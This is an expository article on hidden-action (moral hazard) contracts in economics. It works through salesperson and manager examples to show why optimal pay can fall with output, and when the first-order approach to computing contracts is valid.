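# Why optimal hidden-action contracts can be non-monotone and fragile

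## The problem: paying for work that cannot be observed

In economics, a hidden-action problem, or moral hazard, arises when one party pays another for work that the payer cannot observe. A company does not see how hard its travelling salesperson tries, and an insurer does not know where a policyholder parks the car. The payer sees only a result, such as a month's orders or a theft claim, which depends on luck as well as effort. Contract theory is the study of which payment rule serves the payer best under these conditions. Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström shared the 2016 Nobel prize in economics for their work on it. The optimal rule is often odd. It may pay less for a better result, or may stop working when one estimate behind it is slightly off.

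### The model

A salesperson makes a convenient case, and it is the one with which Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen begin *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* (2018). The company is the principal, the party who pays and who designs the contract. The salesperson is the agent, who chooses how to act under it. The agent's choice is an action, a, with a private cost c(a) in time and trouble. Suppose that there are only two actions: low effort, which costs the salesperson nothing, and high effort, which is as unpleasant as losing $2,000 a month. The company's profit from the month's orders is the outcome, x, and it comes to nothing, $10,000 or $20,000 with these probabilities:

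| | Poor month ($0) | Fair month ($10,000) | Good month ($20,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low effort | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| High effort | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Average profit is $7,000 under low effort and $13,000 under high effort. Effort changes only the probabilities of the outcomes, so choosing an action amounts to choosing a probability distribution over outcomes, written f(x | a). The economist James Mirrlees introduced this formulation in the 1970s, and Holmström (2016) explains its appeal in his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*. The outcome can also be written as effort plus noise, x = a + ε, but each level of effort then determines one distribution for x, and the noise term is no longer needed once that distribution is known.

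A contract is a rule w(x) that sets what the principal pays for each outcome x. It cannot depend on the action a, which the principal never sees. The principal offers the contract, and the agent accepts or refuses it. If the agent accepts, he chooses an action, the outcome occurs, and the principal pays w(x). When they sign, both parties know the costs, each other's preferences and every number in the table. This strong assumption means that the company can predict what the salesperson will do under any contract, even though it cannot check.

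Write u for the agent's utility from money, Ū for the reservation utility (what the agent could get elsewhere) and E[· | a] for an average over outcomes when the action is a. The principal chooses a contract w together with an intended action a so as to

- maximise E[x − w(x) | a],
- subject to E[u(w(x)) | a] − c(a) ≥ E[u(w(x)) | a′] − c(a′) for every other action a′,
- and E[u(w(x)) | a] − c(a) ≥ Ū.

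The first inequality is the incentive constraint, which requires that the agent do at least as well with the intended action as with any other. There is one such inequality for each alternative a′, and it binds when the agent is indifferent between a′ and the intended action. By convention, an indifferent agent does what the principal prefers, because a tiny extra payment would be enough to make the agent choose that action. The second inequality is the participation constraint, and if it is violated, the agent turns the job down.

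A contract can look sensible and still fail the incentive constraint. *Algorithmic Contract Theory* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) gives an example in which an agent chooses among three actions, which cost the agent 0, 1 and 2 and bring the principal 0, 4 and 6 on average. The possible outcomes are worth 0, 1 and 7 to the principal, and the contract pays the agent 0, 1 and 3 for them. The agent's average pay for the three actions is then 0, 2 and 8/3, or 0, 1 and 2/3 after costs, so the agent takes the middle action. The most costly action would create more total value net of cost (4 rather than 3), but it costs the agent 1 more than the middle action and raises average pay by only 2/3.

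### When hidden effort does no harm

If the company could observe effort, it would pay the salesperson $2,000 for high effort and nothing for low effort. It would keep $11,000 on average, more than the $7,000 that low effort brings. Holmström's *Moral hazard and observability* (1979), the paper that gave the model its standard form, calls this arrangement a forcing contract. The result is the first-best, the outcome the principal could reach without the incentive constraint. The second-best is the best outcome the principal can reach with that constraint. In his lecture, Holmström lists three situations in which the two coincide.

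In the simplest case, effort alone determines sales, so the company can infer effort from sales. It can then pay a fixed wage if sales reach the level that the desired effort would produce, and nothing if they fall short.

Luck also does no harm when the agent is risk-neutral, meaning that only average pay matters to them, and can afford to buy the project. Suppose the salesperson keeps all the profit and pays the company a fixed $11,000 a month. The salesperson's net pay is then −$11,000 in a poor month, −$1,000 in a fair one and $9,000 in a good one. High effort yields $2,000 on average, which exactly covers its cost, while low effort yields an average loss of $4,000. The salesperson therefore works hard, and the company collects $11,000 every month. Harris and Raviv (1979), in *Optimal Incentive Contracts with Imperfect Information*, proved the general version. Under any contract, even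 one that depends on the action itself, the principal receives some average amount. If the agent instead pays that amount as a fixed sum and keeps the rest, the principal is no worse off. The agent can repeat the old action and get the same average as before, and may find a better one. The principal therefore gains nothing from observing a risk-neutral agent's actions, so long as the agent can pay the fixed sum.

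In the remaining situation, some outcomes prove that the agent shirked. Suppose x is equally likely to lie anywhere between a and a + 1, where a is the agent's effort. If the agent supplies the first-best effort, the outcome never falls below that level, so the company can pay a fixed wage for every outcome at or above it and impose a punishment for any outcome below. An agent who falls short by δ, where δ is at most 1, is punished with probability δ. If each extra unit of effort is more burdensome than the last, the shortfall saves the agent at most δ times the marginal cost of first-best effort. A punishment that lowers the agent's utility by that marginal cost is therefore enough to deter any shortfall of up to 1, and an agent who supplies the first-best effort never suffers it. In the sales table, no outcome proves shirking, since even a diligent salesperson has a poor month one time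 in five.

### Two frictions

Hidden effort is thus necessary but not sufficient for a contracting problem, as the economics course text *Limited Liability and Risk Aversion* states explicitly. If the salesperson could buy the month's business at a fair price and did not mind the swings in income, that sale would solve the problem. Few salespeople meet both conditions. Theorists rule out the sale in one of two ways.

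Limited liability puts a floor under the payments, usually w(x) ≥ 0, so that money flows only from the principal to the agent. The sale contract breaks this rule in a poor month, when the salesperson owes $11,000. Raising every payment by $11,000 would restore the floor and preserve the incentives, but it would also give the salesperson the entire profit. Any contract that meets the floor and motivates high effort must leave the salesperson some surplus over the reservation utility, which economists call a rent. A salesperson who slacks off still has a fair or good month half the time and a poor one the other half, so any contract that pays something for some outcome pays a slacker something on average. The incentive constraint requires that a hard worker get at least as much after the cost of effort. The company cannot recover the rent by charging for the job, so it weighs the rent against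 the value of the effort. Sappington's *Limited Liability Contracts* shows that such a limit on penalties changes the principal's best strategy even when the agent is risk-neutral.

A risk-averse agent prefers a certain sum to a gamble with the same average. We model this with a concave u, so that each further dollar adds less utility than the last. Let the salesperson's utility be the square root of monthly pay in thousands of dollars, less 0.6 for high effort, and let another job offer a utility of 2. If the company could observe effort, it could pay a flat $6,760 for high effort, because the square root of 6.76 is 2.6. If it cannot, a flat wage gives the salesperson no reason to work hard. Payments of $1,690, $5,290 and $10,890 for the three outcomes give just enough reason, because average utility from pay is 2.6 under high effort and 2.0 under low effort, a difference equal to the 0.6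 lost to high effort. This contract costs the company $7,370 on average, and the extra $610 compensates the salesperson for the uncertainty. A better contract could reduce that extra cost slightly, but none could eliminate it, because pay must vary to motivate effort and a risk-averse agent requires a higher average when pay varies.

Either risk aversion or limited liability is enough to make the problem nontrivial. The older economics literature mostly uses risk aversion, while computer scientists tend to use a risk-neutral agent with limited liability, which keeps the principal's problem linear in the payments. *Broad Validity of the First-Order Approach in Moral Hazard* (Azevedo and Wolff, 2025) combines the two. In its main example, the owner of a small firm hires a manager who has $50,000 of savings and logarithmic utility, and can never pay the manager less than zero.

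### Outcomes as evidence of effort

Pay can depend only on the outcome, so it can encourage effort only to the extent that effort changes the odds of each outcome. Promising one more dollar in a good month costs the company 50 cents on average under high effort. Under low effort the salesperson would collect only 20 cents on average, so the promise makes high effort 30 cents more attractive. An extra dollar in a fair month costs 30 cents and has no effect on incentives, because fair months are equally likely either way. An extra dollar in a poor month costs 20 cents and makes high effort 30 cents less attractive.

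The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an outcome indicates one action rather than another. It is the outcome's probability under the first action divided by its probability under the second, here f(x | high) / f(x | low). An outcome is evidence for high effort if the ratio is above one and against it if the ratio is below one. The table below gives the ratios for the salesperson and for a second product line, where hard work mostly turns poor months into fair ones and a good month depends more on whether a large customer happens to call.

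| | Poor month | Fair month | Good month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low effort, both lines | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| High effort, first line | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Likelihood ratio, first line | 0.4 | 1 | 2.5 |
| High effort, second line | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Likelihood ratio, second line | 0.2 | 2 | 1.5 |

The ratio on the first line rises with profit, so better outcomes are always stronger evidence of higher effort. This property is called the monotone likelihood ratio condition (MLRC). The second line violates it because a fair month is stronger evidence of higher effort than a good month.

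When effort can vary continuously, there is no single alternative action to compare with, so the score replaces the likelihood ratio. The score is the derivative of log f(x | a) with respect to a, which is roughly the proportional change in the probability of the outcome per unit of extra effort. Many economists also call the score a likelihood ratio. If output follows a bell curve centred on effort, with standard deviation σ, the score is (x − a)/σ². With a standard deviation of $20,000, as in Azevedo and Wolff's example, a result $20,000 above the expected one has a score of 0.05 per thousand dollars, so effort that adds $1,000 to average output makes that result about 5 per cent more likely.

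Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, showed that the MLRC holds exactly when the score rises with output at every level of effort, because the logarithm of a likelihood ratio is the sum of all the scores between the lower effort and the higher. He also showed that, under the strict MLRC, a better outcome leaves an observer with a higher opinion of the agent's effort than a worse one would, whatever the observer believed beforehand.

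Many textbook distributions satisfy the MLRC, including the bell curve, the exponential and the Poisson, but Student's t distribution does not. It resembles the bell curve but makes extreme results more likely. Its score rises up to a point above the centre and then falls back towards zero, so an extremely high result is mostly evidence of luck.

The MLRC requires more than first-order stochastic dominance, the condition that, for every threshold, higher effort makes an outcome above it at least as likely. The second product line meets this condition because high effort raises the chance of at least a fair month from 0.5 to 0.9, and the chance of a good month from 0.2 to 0.3. Anyone who prefers more profit to less would choose the high-effort distribution, yet the MLRC fails.

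Stochastic dominance does not imply the MLRC, but the MLRC does imply stochastic dominance. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Homework 1* (2017), from a course in economic theory, sets the proof of this second claim as an exercise. Each row of probabilities sums to one, so a rising ratio must start below one and end above it, unless effort has no effect. High effort makes outcomes below the crossing point less likely and outcomes above it more likely, so it can only raise the chance of exceeding any threshold. Holmström points out that stochastic dominance holds whenever output is effort plus noise, whatever the distribution of the noise. The MLRC, however, depends on the shape of that distribution, about which a company may know very little.

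A contract is non-monotone if it pays the agent less for some better outcome than for a worse one. It is fragile if a small error in one of the principal's assumptions, such as a probability, a cost or the list of actions open to the agent, can change the agent's choice of action or cost the principal far more than its size would suggest.

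## Computing a contract with the first-order approach

When effort can vary continuously, the principal faces infinitely many incentive constraints, one for each level of effort the agent might choose instead. The first-order approach, the usual solution, replaces them with a single equation requiring that no small change in effort benefits the agent. This can fail because the agent may still prefer to make no effort at all, even when small changes don't help. When the approach works, the best contract follows from a short calculation.

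### One level of effort at a time

The calculation has two stages, which Georgiadis (2022), in *Contracting with Moral Hazard*, traces to a 1983 paper by Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart. The principal first picks an intended effort, a₀, and finds the cheapest contract that induces it. Fixing effort also fixes average output, so she only has to minimise the wage bill. She then repeats this for other levels of effort and compares the profits.

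Write s(x) for the score of outcome x at the intended effort. A little more effort changes the probability of each outcome in proportion to its score, so it changes the agent's average utility from pay by E[u(w(x))·s(x) | a₀] per unit of effort. The local condition sets this gain equal to the marginal cost of effort:

E[u(w(x))·s(x) | a₀] = c′(a₀).

The score averages to zero at a₀ because the probabilities sum to one at every effort level. The left-hand side is therefore the covariance between the agent's utility from pay and the score, and it is zero under a flat wage.

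The principal minimises average pay subject to this condition and the participation constraint. The standard tool is a Lagrangian, which puts a price on each constraint and adds any shortfall, at that price, to the wage bill. With λ as the price on participation, μ as the price on incentives and every average taken at a₀, it reads

E[w(x)] + λ{Ū + c(a₀) − E[u(w(x))]} + μ{c′(a₀) − E[u(w(x))·s(x)]}.

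This looks hard to minimise, since the unknown is a whole function. But each average is a sum over outcomes, and the payment for one particular outcome x appears in only one term of that sum:

f(x | a₀)·{w(x) − [λ + μ·s(x)]·u(w(x))}.

The principal can therefore choose the payment for each outcome separately, as Holmström (2016), in *Lecture Slides*, explains to his MIT students. Setting the derivative with respect to w(x) to zero gives

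1/u′(w(x)) = λ + μ·s(x).

Mirrlees found this equation in the 1970s, and Holmström extended it in 1979 to contracts with upper and lower limits on pay. Where the equation gives a payment below the floor, the principal pays the floor. The solution is a minimum because the problem can be restated so that she chooses the agent's utility in each outcome instead of the money. Both constraints are then linear and the cost of providing utility is convex, so each outcome has exactly one best payment and a lottery over payments never helps.

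### What the multipliers measure

The left-hand side, 1/u′(w), is the dollar cost of giving the agent one more unit of utility when he receives w. For a risk-averse agent, this cost rises with w. Under perfect insurance it would be the same in every outcome. The term μ·s(x) measures how far the contract departs from perfect insurance to motivate effort.

The multiplier λ is how much the wage bill rises when the agent's reservation utility goes up by one unit. When no payment is at the floor, λ also equals the average of 1/u′(w(x)), because the scores average to zero. It must then be positive, since a principal giving the agent more than his reservation utility could lower the agent's utility by the same amount in every outcome without changing his incentives. A floor on payments prevents this, so λ can be zero.

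The multiplier μ is the increase in the wage bill when the marginal cost of effort rises by one unit. If μ were zero, pay would be flat and the covariance in the local condition would be zero. If μ were negative, pay would fall as the score rose, and the covariance would be negative. The covariance must equal the marginal cost of effort, which is positive, so μ must be positive.

Only λ and μ remain to be found. Azevedo and Wolff show that for each λ exactly one μ satisfies the local condition, and that the agent's utility never falls as λ rises and μ adjusts to match. The principal can therefore start at λ = 0, find the matching μ, and raise λ, updating μ each time, until the agent is willing to accept.

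The principal then chooses which effort to induce. Her profit at each a₀ is average output minus the lowest wage bill that induces a₀. Georgiadis notes that a simple search over the range of efforts will find the best one, although the profit curve may have more than one peak. At an interior optimum, the principal would still gain if the agent worked slightly harder under the same contract. Holmström showed that this gain equals the cost of the stronger incentives needed to induce the extra effort, so she doesn't ask for more.

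### Two actions, and pay as if by inference

With only two actions the incentive constraint is already a single inequality, so the calculation needs no shortcut. The same steps lead to the version in Holmström's Nobel lecture, for a principal who wants high effort:

1/u′(w(x)) = λ + μ·[1 − f(x | low)/f(x | high)].

The bracket is one minus the inverse of the likelihood ratio. For the salesperson on the first product line, the ratios of 0.4, 1 and 2.5 make it −1.5, 0 and 0.6. Utility is the square root of pay in thousands of dollars, so 1/u′(w) is twice that square root. The two constraints give λ = 5.2 and μ ≈ 1.9, so the company pays $1,372 in a poor month, $6,760 in a fair one and $10,058 in a good one. The average wage bill is $7,331, $39 less than under the earlier contract for the same salesperson. The company can get low effort by paying a flat $4,000, which leaves it $3,000 a month.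 High effort leaves it $5,669, so the company asks for high effort.

A fair month is equally likely under either effort level, and it earns exactly the flat wage that the company would pay if it could observe the salesperson's effort. This match is special to square-root utility. The company adds a bonus to this wage after a good month and makes a deduction after a poor one. Holmström concludes that the contract pays as if the principal were using the outcome to infer what the agent did, with larger bonuses and penalties where the evidence is stronger.

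In equilibrium, however, the company knows that the salesperson worked hard, because it designed the contract to make him do so. It therefore knows that a poor month was bad luck, but it cuts his pay anyway. If it promised to forgive poor months, he would slack, because slacking would no longer risk a pay cut.

Likelihoods matter because they determine what incentives cost. In the earlier calculation, promising an extra dollar for a good month adds 30 cents of incentive for 50 cents of expected cost. That ratio, 0.6, is the bracket for a good month. In general, the bracket measures incentive per unit of expected cost. Georgiadis explains that a large reward for an informative but rare outcome does much to motivate the agent, and the principal seldom has to pay it.

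The formula does not depend on how much the principal values the outcome. Holmström points out in his slides that the solution keeps the same form if a risk-neutral principal earns some other amount π(x) from outcome x. Once she has chosen which effort to induce, output matters to the contract only as a signal of effort, so there is no reason to pay more for an outcome merely because it is worth more.

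This result depends on restricting the agent's choices. In the standard model he picks one number, which determines the whole distribution of output. Georgiadis, Ravid and Szentes (2024), in *Flexible Moral Hazard Problems*, let him choose any distribution over a given range of outputs, at a cost that rises as the distribution improves in the sense of first-order stochastic dominance. In their model the wage rises with output.

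### Which signals belong in the contract

The inference reading also determines what besides output should affect pay. Suppose both parties can observe a second signal, y, such as a rival's sales or a supervisor's impression. The formula still holds with the joint probability of x and y in place of the probability of x alone, so pay should depend on y exactly when the likelihood ratio does. An additional signal is therefore valuable if and only if it carries information about the agent's action that x does not, a result known as the informativeness principle. Equivalently, y is worthless when x is a sufficient statistic for the pair. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016), written for the Nobel prize, credits Holmström with the full result and Steven Shavell, who published in the same year, with the "if" half.

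Both halves have short proofs. Suppose first that y adds nothing, so that once x is known, the distribution of y does not depend on effort. A contract that varies with y then makes the agent bear risk unrelated to his effort. For each x, the principal can replace the varying payment with a sure one that gives the agent the same average utility. The agent's incentives do not change, and because he is risk-averse, the sure payment is smaller than the average of the payments it replaces. If y does add something, the principal can pay slightly more when y points to effort and slightly less when it points the other way, keeping the average unchanged. For a small enough adjustment, the principal pays almost nothing to compensate the agent for the extra risk, while the gain in incentives is proportional to the adjustment. Even a very noisy signal therefore has some value if it is free to collect.

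The principle does not quantify that value. Holmström also warns that the principle can fail when the principal considers only a limited class of contracts, such as linear ones.

The principle can also rule out a signal, as in burglary insurance. Suppose that a careful policyholder suffers a break-in with probability 0.02 a year and a careless one with probability 0.04, and that care has no effect on how much the burglar takes. The likelihood ratio for a break-in is then 0.5 whether the loss is $500 or $20,000, so the size of the loss adds no evidence about care beyond the burglary itself. A risk-neutral insurer should therefore charge the same deductible for every burglary and cover the rest of the loss. If care also made large losses relatively rarer, a large loss would be stronger evidence of carelessness, and the policyholder should bear a growing share of it on top of the deductible.

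### Log utility and normal output

The formula has two parts. The distribution of output determines the score, and the agent's utility function determines how pay responds to it. Azevedo and Wolff (first version March 2025, latest revision September 2026) give closed forms for both parts.

In their example of the manager with logarithmic utility, write w₀ for the savings, so that total wealth is w₀ + w. The derivative of the logarithm is one over wealth, so 1/u′ is simply wealth itself. Substituting this and the score for normal output into the formula and applying the floor gives

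w(x) = max{0, λ − w₀ + μ·(x − a₀)/σ²}.

Pay is zero up to some level of output and rises linearly above that level. Azevedo and Wolff compare this to a stock option, which is worth nothing until the share price passes a set level, the strike price.

The September 2026 version sets both savings and σ at $50,000 and the cost of effort at a²/30,000, with a in thousands of dollars. If the intended effort is 100, average output is $100,000, and setting λ = 100 makes pay $50,000 when output is exactly as expected. Solving the local condition numerically gives a slope of about 0.70, so the manager earns nothing until output reaches a strike price of roughly $28,000 and then keeps about 70 cents of each further dollar. Average pay is about $51,000. After the cost of effort, the manager is as well off as with a sure wage of just under $19,000 for no effort. If the owner could observe effort, a flat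 wage of about $46,000 would secure the same effort and leave the manager equally well off. A manager with a better alternative would require a higher λ, which lowers the strike price.

The floor is essential here, because a low enough output makes λ + μ·s(x) negative, and no payment satisfies the formula then.

For other distributions, only the score in the formula changes. The third column below shows the resulting shape of pay above the floor when utility is logarithmic.

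| Distribution of output | Score | Pay as output rises |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, mean a | (x − a)/σ² | Straight line |
| Poisson, mean a | (x − a)/a | Straight line |
| Exponential, mean a | (x − a)/a² | Straight line |
| Binomial, n trials with success probability a | (x − na)/(a − a²) | Straight line |
| Lognormal, log output has mean a | (log x − a)/σ² | Rises ever more slowly |
| Student's t, d degrees of freedom | (d + 1)(x − a)/(dσ² + (x − a)²) | Falls, rises, then falls again |

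The first four belong to exponential families with a linear sufficient statistic, for which the score is a straight line in output. Log utility then makes the contract piecewise linear. Marcus Opp reached this result independently in a 2025 working paper, as Azevedo and Wolff acknowledge. He also worked out the exponential case in full. With limited liability, the contract is a straight line when the intended effort is low and has a kink when the intended effort is high. Accounting researchers had noticed the link between log utility and linear pay by 1999, but they assumed that the first-order approach was valid.

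Other utility functions turn the straight line into a curve. With constant absolute risk aversion, pay above the floor rises with the logarithm of λ + μ·s(x), so a linear score produces a contract that flattens out. Square-root utility instead makes the contract steepen. In Holmström's 1979 example, a repairman's effort a, which gives him disutility a², sets the average time a machine runs before it breaks down. Running time is exponential and worth 1 per unit to the owner, and the repairman's utility from pay is 2√w. With λ at one half, the best effort is also one half, and the contract is w(x) = ¼(x + ½)². Once the machine has run for more than 1.5 units of time, further running time raises the repairman's pay by more than it is worth to the owner.

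### When pay rises with output

For any risk-averse agent, 1/u′(w) increases with w. Since μ is positive, a higher score therefore means a higher payment, or an equal one where the floor applies. Above the floor, pay rises with output exactly when the score does. In the two-action version, the likelihood ratio replaces the score, so the condition for pay to rise with output is the MLRC.

On the second product line, a fair month is better evidence of hard work than a good one, so the optimal contract pays more for the fair month. With the same salesperson and the same cost of effort, the formula gives $1,573 for a poor month, $7,663 for a fair month and $7,356 for a good one. The company pays $307 less for a good month than for a fair one, even though the good month brings in $10,000 more. Any other contract that induces high effort would cost the company more.

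A contract from this formula can therefore fall as output rises only if the score falls somewhere. If the score rises throughout and the optimal contract still has a shape the formula cannot produce, the local condition must have left out an incentive constraint that matters. This happens in Azevedo and Wolff's normal-output example. The score there is a straight line, so the formula allows only a contract that is flat at first and then rises in a straight line. The optimal contract has that form at every positive reservation wage they plot. At a reservation wage of −$1,000 it is visibly curved, because the manager's best alternative to the intended effort is then almost no effort, rather than slightly less effort.

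## Checking whether the first-order solution is valid

The first-order condition holds at the agent's best action, but it also holds at lower local maxima, at local minima and at flat points that are neither. A contract can therefore satisfy the condition at the intended effort even though the agent prefers a very different effort. Rogerson (1985), in *The First-Order Approach to Principal-Agent Problems*, calls the approach generally invalid for this reason. Holmström used the approach in 1979 but admitted that he had to leave open whether it was valid.

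The first-order approach drops some incentive constraints and finds the cheapest contract that meets the local condition. Every contract that induces an intermediate level of effort meets this condition, so if the candidate the approach finds also satisfies the full incentive constraint, it is optimal. If it doesn't, the agent won't choose the effort the principal intended, and the computed wage bill is only a lower bound on the true one.

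### Mirrlees's counterexample

Mirrlees gave the classic example of failure in a paper that circulated in 1975 and appeared in print in 1999. Let a be the agent's choice and b a number that the principal sets. The agent chooses a to maximise

b·exp(−(a + 1)²) + exp(−(a − 1)²),

and the principal, who foresees his choice, sets b to minimise (a − 1)² + (b − 2)². Ideally she would have a = 1 and b = 2. Kirkegaard (2013), in *Local Incentive Compatibility in Moral Hazard Problems*, suggests thinking of b as a bonus. The agent receives it with a probability of roughly exp(−(a + 1)²), and the other term reflects what his action costs him.

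The agent's payoff has two hills. One stands near a = −1 and is about b high, and the other stands near a = 1 and is about 1 high. Setting the derivative to zero gives

b = exp(4a)·(1 − a)/(1 + a).

The first-order approach takes this equation as the agent's response and finds the point on the curve closest to the principal's ideal. That point is a ≈ 0.895 and b ≈ 1.99, where the principal's loss is only 0.011. But at that bonus, a ≈ 0.895 is a local maximum that gives the agent a payoff of 1.04, while a ≈ −0.98 gives him 2.01. He therefore chooses a ≈ −0.98, and the principal's loss is about 3.92.

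The two hills are mirror images when b = 1, with tops at about −0.957 and 0.957. As the bonus rises from 0 to 1, the agent's choice falls gradually from 1 to 0.957. Once the bonus exceeds 1, the left-hand hill is higher and he jumps to its top. No bonus can make him choose anything between the two tops. The principal therefore sets b = 1, the largest bonus that doesn't cause the jump, which gives a ≈ 0.957 and a loss of 1.002. She would still gain from a larger bonus if the agent stayed on the right-hand hill. The true solution is therefore not a stationary point of her first-order problem, so she would not find it even by listing every such point.

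Kirkegaard also constructs a simpler example that looks like an employment contract. A project is worth 5 if it goes badly and 9.4 if it goes well. The agent chooses effort a between 0 and 2/3, which lowers his utility by a, and the project goes well with probability a + (a² − a³)/2. His utility from pay is its square root, and he can get a utility of 2 elsewhere. The first-order approach gives an effort of 0.464 and payments of about 4.03 if the project goes badly and 8.31 if it goes well. An agent who accepts this contract and exerts no effort receives 4.03 for certain, which gives him a utility of 2.007, slightly more than the 2 he would get from working as intended.

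The principal expects a profit of 1.033 from the first-order contract but gets 0.973, less than the 1 she could have made by paying a flat 4 and asking for no effort. In her best contract, she asks for an effort of exactly ½ and pays 4 for failure and about 8.35 for success. She then earns 1.031, and the agent is indifferent between working and idling. The first-order solution fails because effort has increasing returns up to 1/3, meaning each extra bit of effort raises the chance of success by more than the last.

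### Rogerson's conditions

The first-order approach is valid if the agent's expected utility is concave in effort, because any effort level that satisfies the first-order condition then maximizes that utility. Rogerson proved that the MLRC and the convexity of the distribution function condition (CDFC) are together enough for the approach to be valid. The CDFC requires F(x | a), the probability that the outcome is x or worse, to be convex in effort a for every x, so that extra effort lowers this probability at a diminishing rate.

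The proof integrates the agent's average utility from pay by parts. With x_H as the highest possible outcome,

∫ u(w(x))·f(x | a) dx = u(w(x_H)) − ∫ F(x | a) du(w(x)).

The agent's utility from pay can be treated as a staircase, with a step up at each outcome. An agent who achieves the best outcome collects every step. Otherwise he loses each step he fails to reach, and F is the probability of missing a given step. If pay never falls as output rises, no step is negative, and under the CDFC the probability of missing each one is convex in effort. The expected loss is then also convex, so expected utility from pay is concave. It remains concave after subtracting a convex cost of effort.

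Under the MLRC, the pay formula never lowers pay as output rises, so no step is negative. This result depends on μ being positive, which follows from the local condition alone, without assuming that the first-order approach is valid.

Kirkegaard shows that, under mild assumptions, the CDFC is also the weakest condition on the distribution that guarantees the first-order solution is valid when pay can be any increasing function of output. If F is not convex in effort at some threshold, a single bonus for clearing that threshold can satisfy the local condition at an effort the agent would not choose.

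*The First-Order Approach when the Cost of Effort is Money* (Fagart and Fluet, 2012) points out that most commonly used distributions violate the CDFC. The normal distribution is one of them. For example, suppose a manager's output is normally distributed with a standard deviation of $50,000, and the manager gets a bonus for reaching $150,000. Effort is measured by the average output it produces.

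| Effort | Chance of reaching $150,000 |
|---|---|
| $0 | 0.1% |
| $50,000 | 2.3% |
| $100,000 | 15.9% |
| $150,000 | 50% |

Each additional $50,000 of effort raises the chance of success by more than the last, so returns to effort are increasing over the whole range. Ambitious targets also produce increasing returns under the lognormal, exponential, Poisson and Student's t distributions, and under the binomial with more than one trial.

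Conlon's *Two New Conditions Supporting the First-Order Approach to Multi-Signal Principal-Agent Problems* (2009) notes that the CDFC must fail when the signal becomes very accurate. If output reveals effort almost exactly, the agent is nearly certain to miss a target until his effort reaches the required level, and nearly certain to hit it afterwards. The probability of missing the target therefore stays near one and then falls sharply as effort rises, so it cannot be convex in effort, which the CDFC requires.

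Some distributions satisfy both of Rogerson's conditions. His example is F(x | a) = (x/x_H)^a, for outcomes between 0 and x_H. A more natural case is a mixture, in which effort determines the probability that the outcome comes from a good distribution rather than a bad one. Suppose the salesperson can work hard for any fraction a of the month, and the outcome follows the high-effort row of the sales table with probability a and the low-effort row otherwise. Every cumulative probability is then linear in a, and therefore weakly convex, as the CDFC requires.

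The first-order approach does not require the MLRC when effort only shifts weight between two fixed distributions, a result that Kirkegaard credits to Rongzhu Ke. The agent's expected utility is then a constant plus p(a)·C − c(a), where p(a) is the weight on the good distribution and C is how much higher his expected utility from pay is under that distribution than under the other. The local condition implies that C is positive, so a concave p makes the whole expression concave. If effort works this way in the second product line, where a fair month is better evidence of effort than a good one, the approach is therefore valid even if the contract pays less for the good month.

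### Jewitt's conditions

Jewitt (1988), in *Justifying the First-Order Approach to Principal-Agent Problems*, called the CDFC unsatisfactory and found a way around it. He asked less of the distribution and, in exchange, used more information about the shape of the contract. Conlon's *Supplement* (2009) to his own paper sets out the one-signal conditions with Jewitt's original proof, which had not appeared in print:

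- The score rises with output, but never at an increasing rate.
- The agent's utility from pay is a concave function of λ + μ·s(x), the right-hand side of the pay formula.
- The average shortfall of output below any target falls with effort, at a diminishing rate.

The conditions on the score and on utility make the agent's utility from pay increase with output at a decreasing rate. Such a curve is approximately a constant plus a sum of capped ramps, each of which rises with output up to a target and then stays flat. The average value of a capped ramp is a constant minus the average shortfall below its target, so the last condition makes it concave in effort. The agent's average utility from pay is therefore also concave in effort, since it is a constant plus a sum of these averages.

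The shortfall condition is much easier to satisfy than the CDFC. If output is effort plus noise, then for any draw of the noise, the shortfall shrinks one for one with effort until it reaches zero. The shortfall is therefore convex in effort for each draw, and averaging over draws preserves convexity, so the normal distribution satisfies the condition. The exponential does too, by the same reasoning, with output equal to effort multiplied by noise.

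The utility condition holds for logarithmic utility and for constant absolute risk aversion. For power functions, it requires a coefficient of relative risk aversion of at least one half, according to *A unifying approach to incentive compatibility in moral hazard problems* (Kirkegaard, 2017), so square-root utility just satisfies it. Kirkegaard also explains the trade-off between Rogerson's and Jewitt's conditions by comparing it to choosing between gambles. First-order stochastic dominance ranks two gambles for everyone who prefers more money, while second-order dominance, a weaker relation, ranks them only for people who are also risk-averse. Similarly, Jewitt's weaker condition on the distribution works only for contracts of a particular curvature.

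Bernard Sinclair-Desgagné extended Rogerson's conditions to cases with several signals in 1994, and Conlon later relaxed the extension. Conlon's version requires that, for any set of results that includes every improvement on its members, the probability of landing in the set rises with effort at a diminishing rate. This requirement must fail when there are enough independent, identically distributed signals, because together they reveal effort too precisely. Under Kirkegaard's version, the first-order approach remains valid with any number of signals if they are independent, each satisfies Rogerson's conditions, and the utility function meets some further curvature conditions, as logarithmic utility does.

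Jewitt's argument fails when payments have a floor, because pay that stays at zero and then starts to rise has a kink and so is not concave. In a passage that Azevedo and Wolff quote, Conlon noted that managers "often receive stock options, face liquidity constraints", and he expected the first-order approach to fail in such cases. The CDFC still justifies the approach when there is a floor, because it makes the agent's utility concave under any rising contract. Conlon took this as a sign of how much the CDFC assumes, not of how widely the approach works.

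Removing the floor does not help either. With normal output and logarithmic utility, Jewitt's conditions on shape all hold. But the pay formula needs the floor in this case, so without one the cost-minimisation problem has no solution and his theorem cannot be applied.

### High reservation utility

That left the approach without justification when output is normal and the manager has logarithmic utility, though economists kept using it in such cases. Earlier authors had looked for conditions under which the approach works at every reservation utility. Azevedo and Wolff instead fix the intended effort and prove that, for a wide class of problems including this one, the approach is valid whenever the reservation utility is high enough. The candidate contract is then the unique optimal contract, even if it looks like a stock option.

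Their theorem requires what they call a safe low-score region, which consists of all outcomes with scores below some cutoff that is zero or lower. The probability of each outcome in this region must be convex in effort over the agent's whole range of effort. Normally distributed output has such a region, which contains every result more than one standard deviation below the lowest effort available. The cost of effort must also be strictly convex, with a second derivative above some positive number. The remaining requirements depend on the agent's utility.

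With logarithmic utility, that lower limit on the second derivative must exceed a measure of how much convexity the distribution could add outside the safe region, divided by the width of that region in scores. If the score has no lower limit, as with normal output, the width is infinite, so the requirement holds whenever the convexity is finite.

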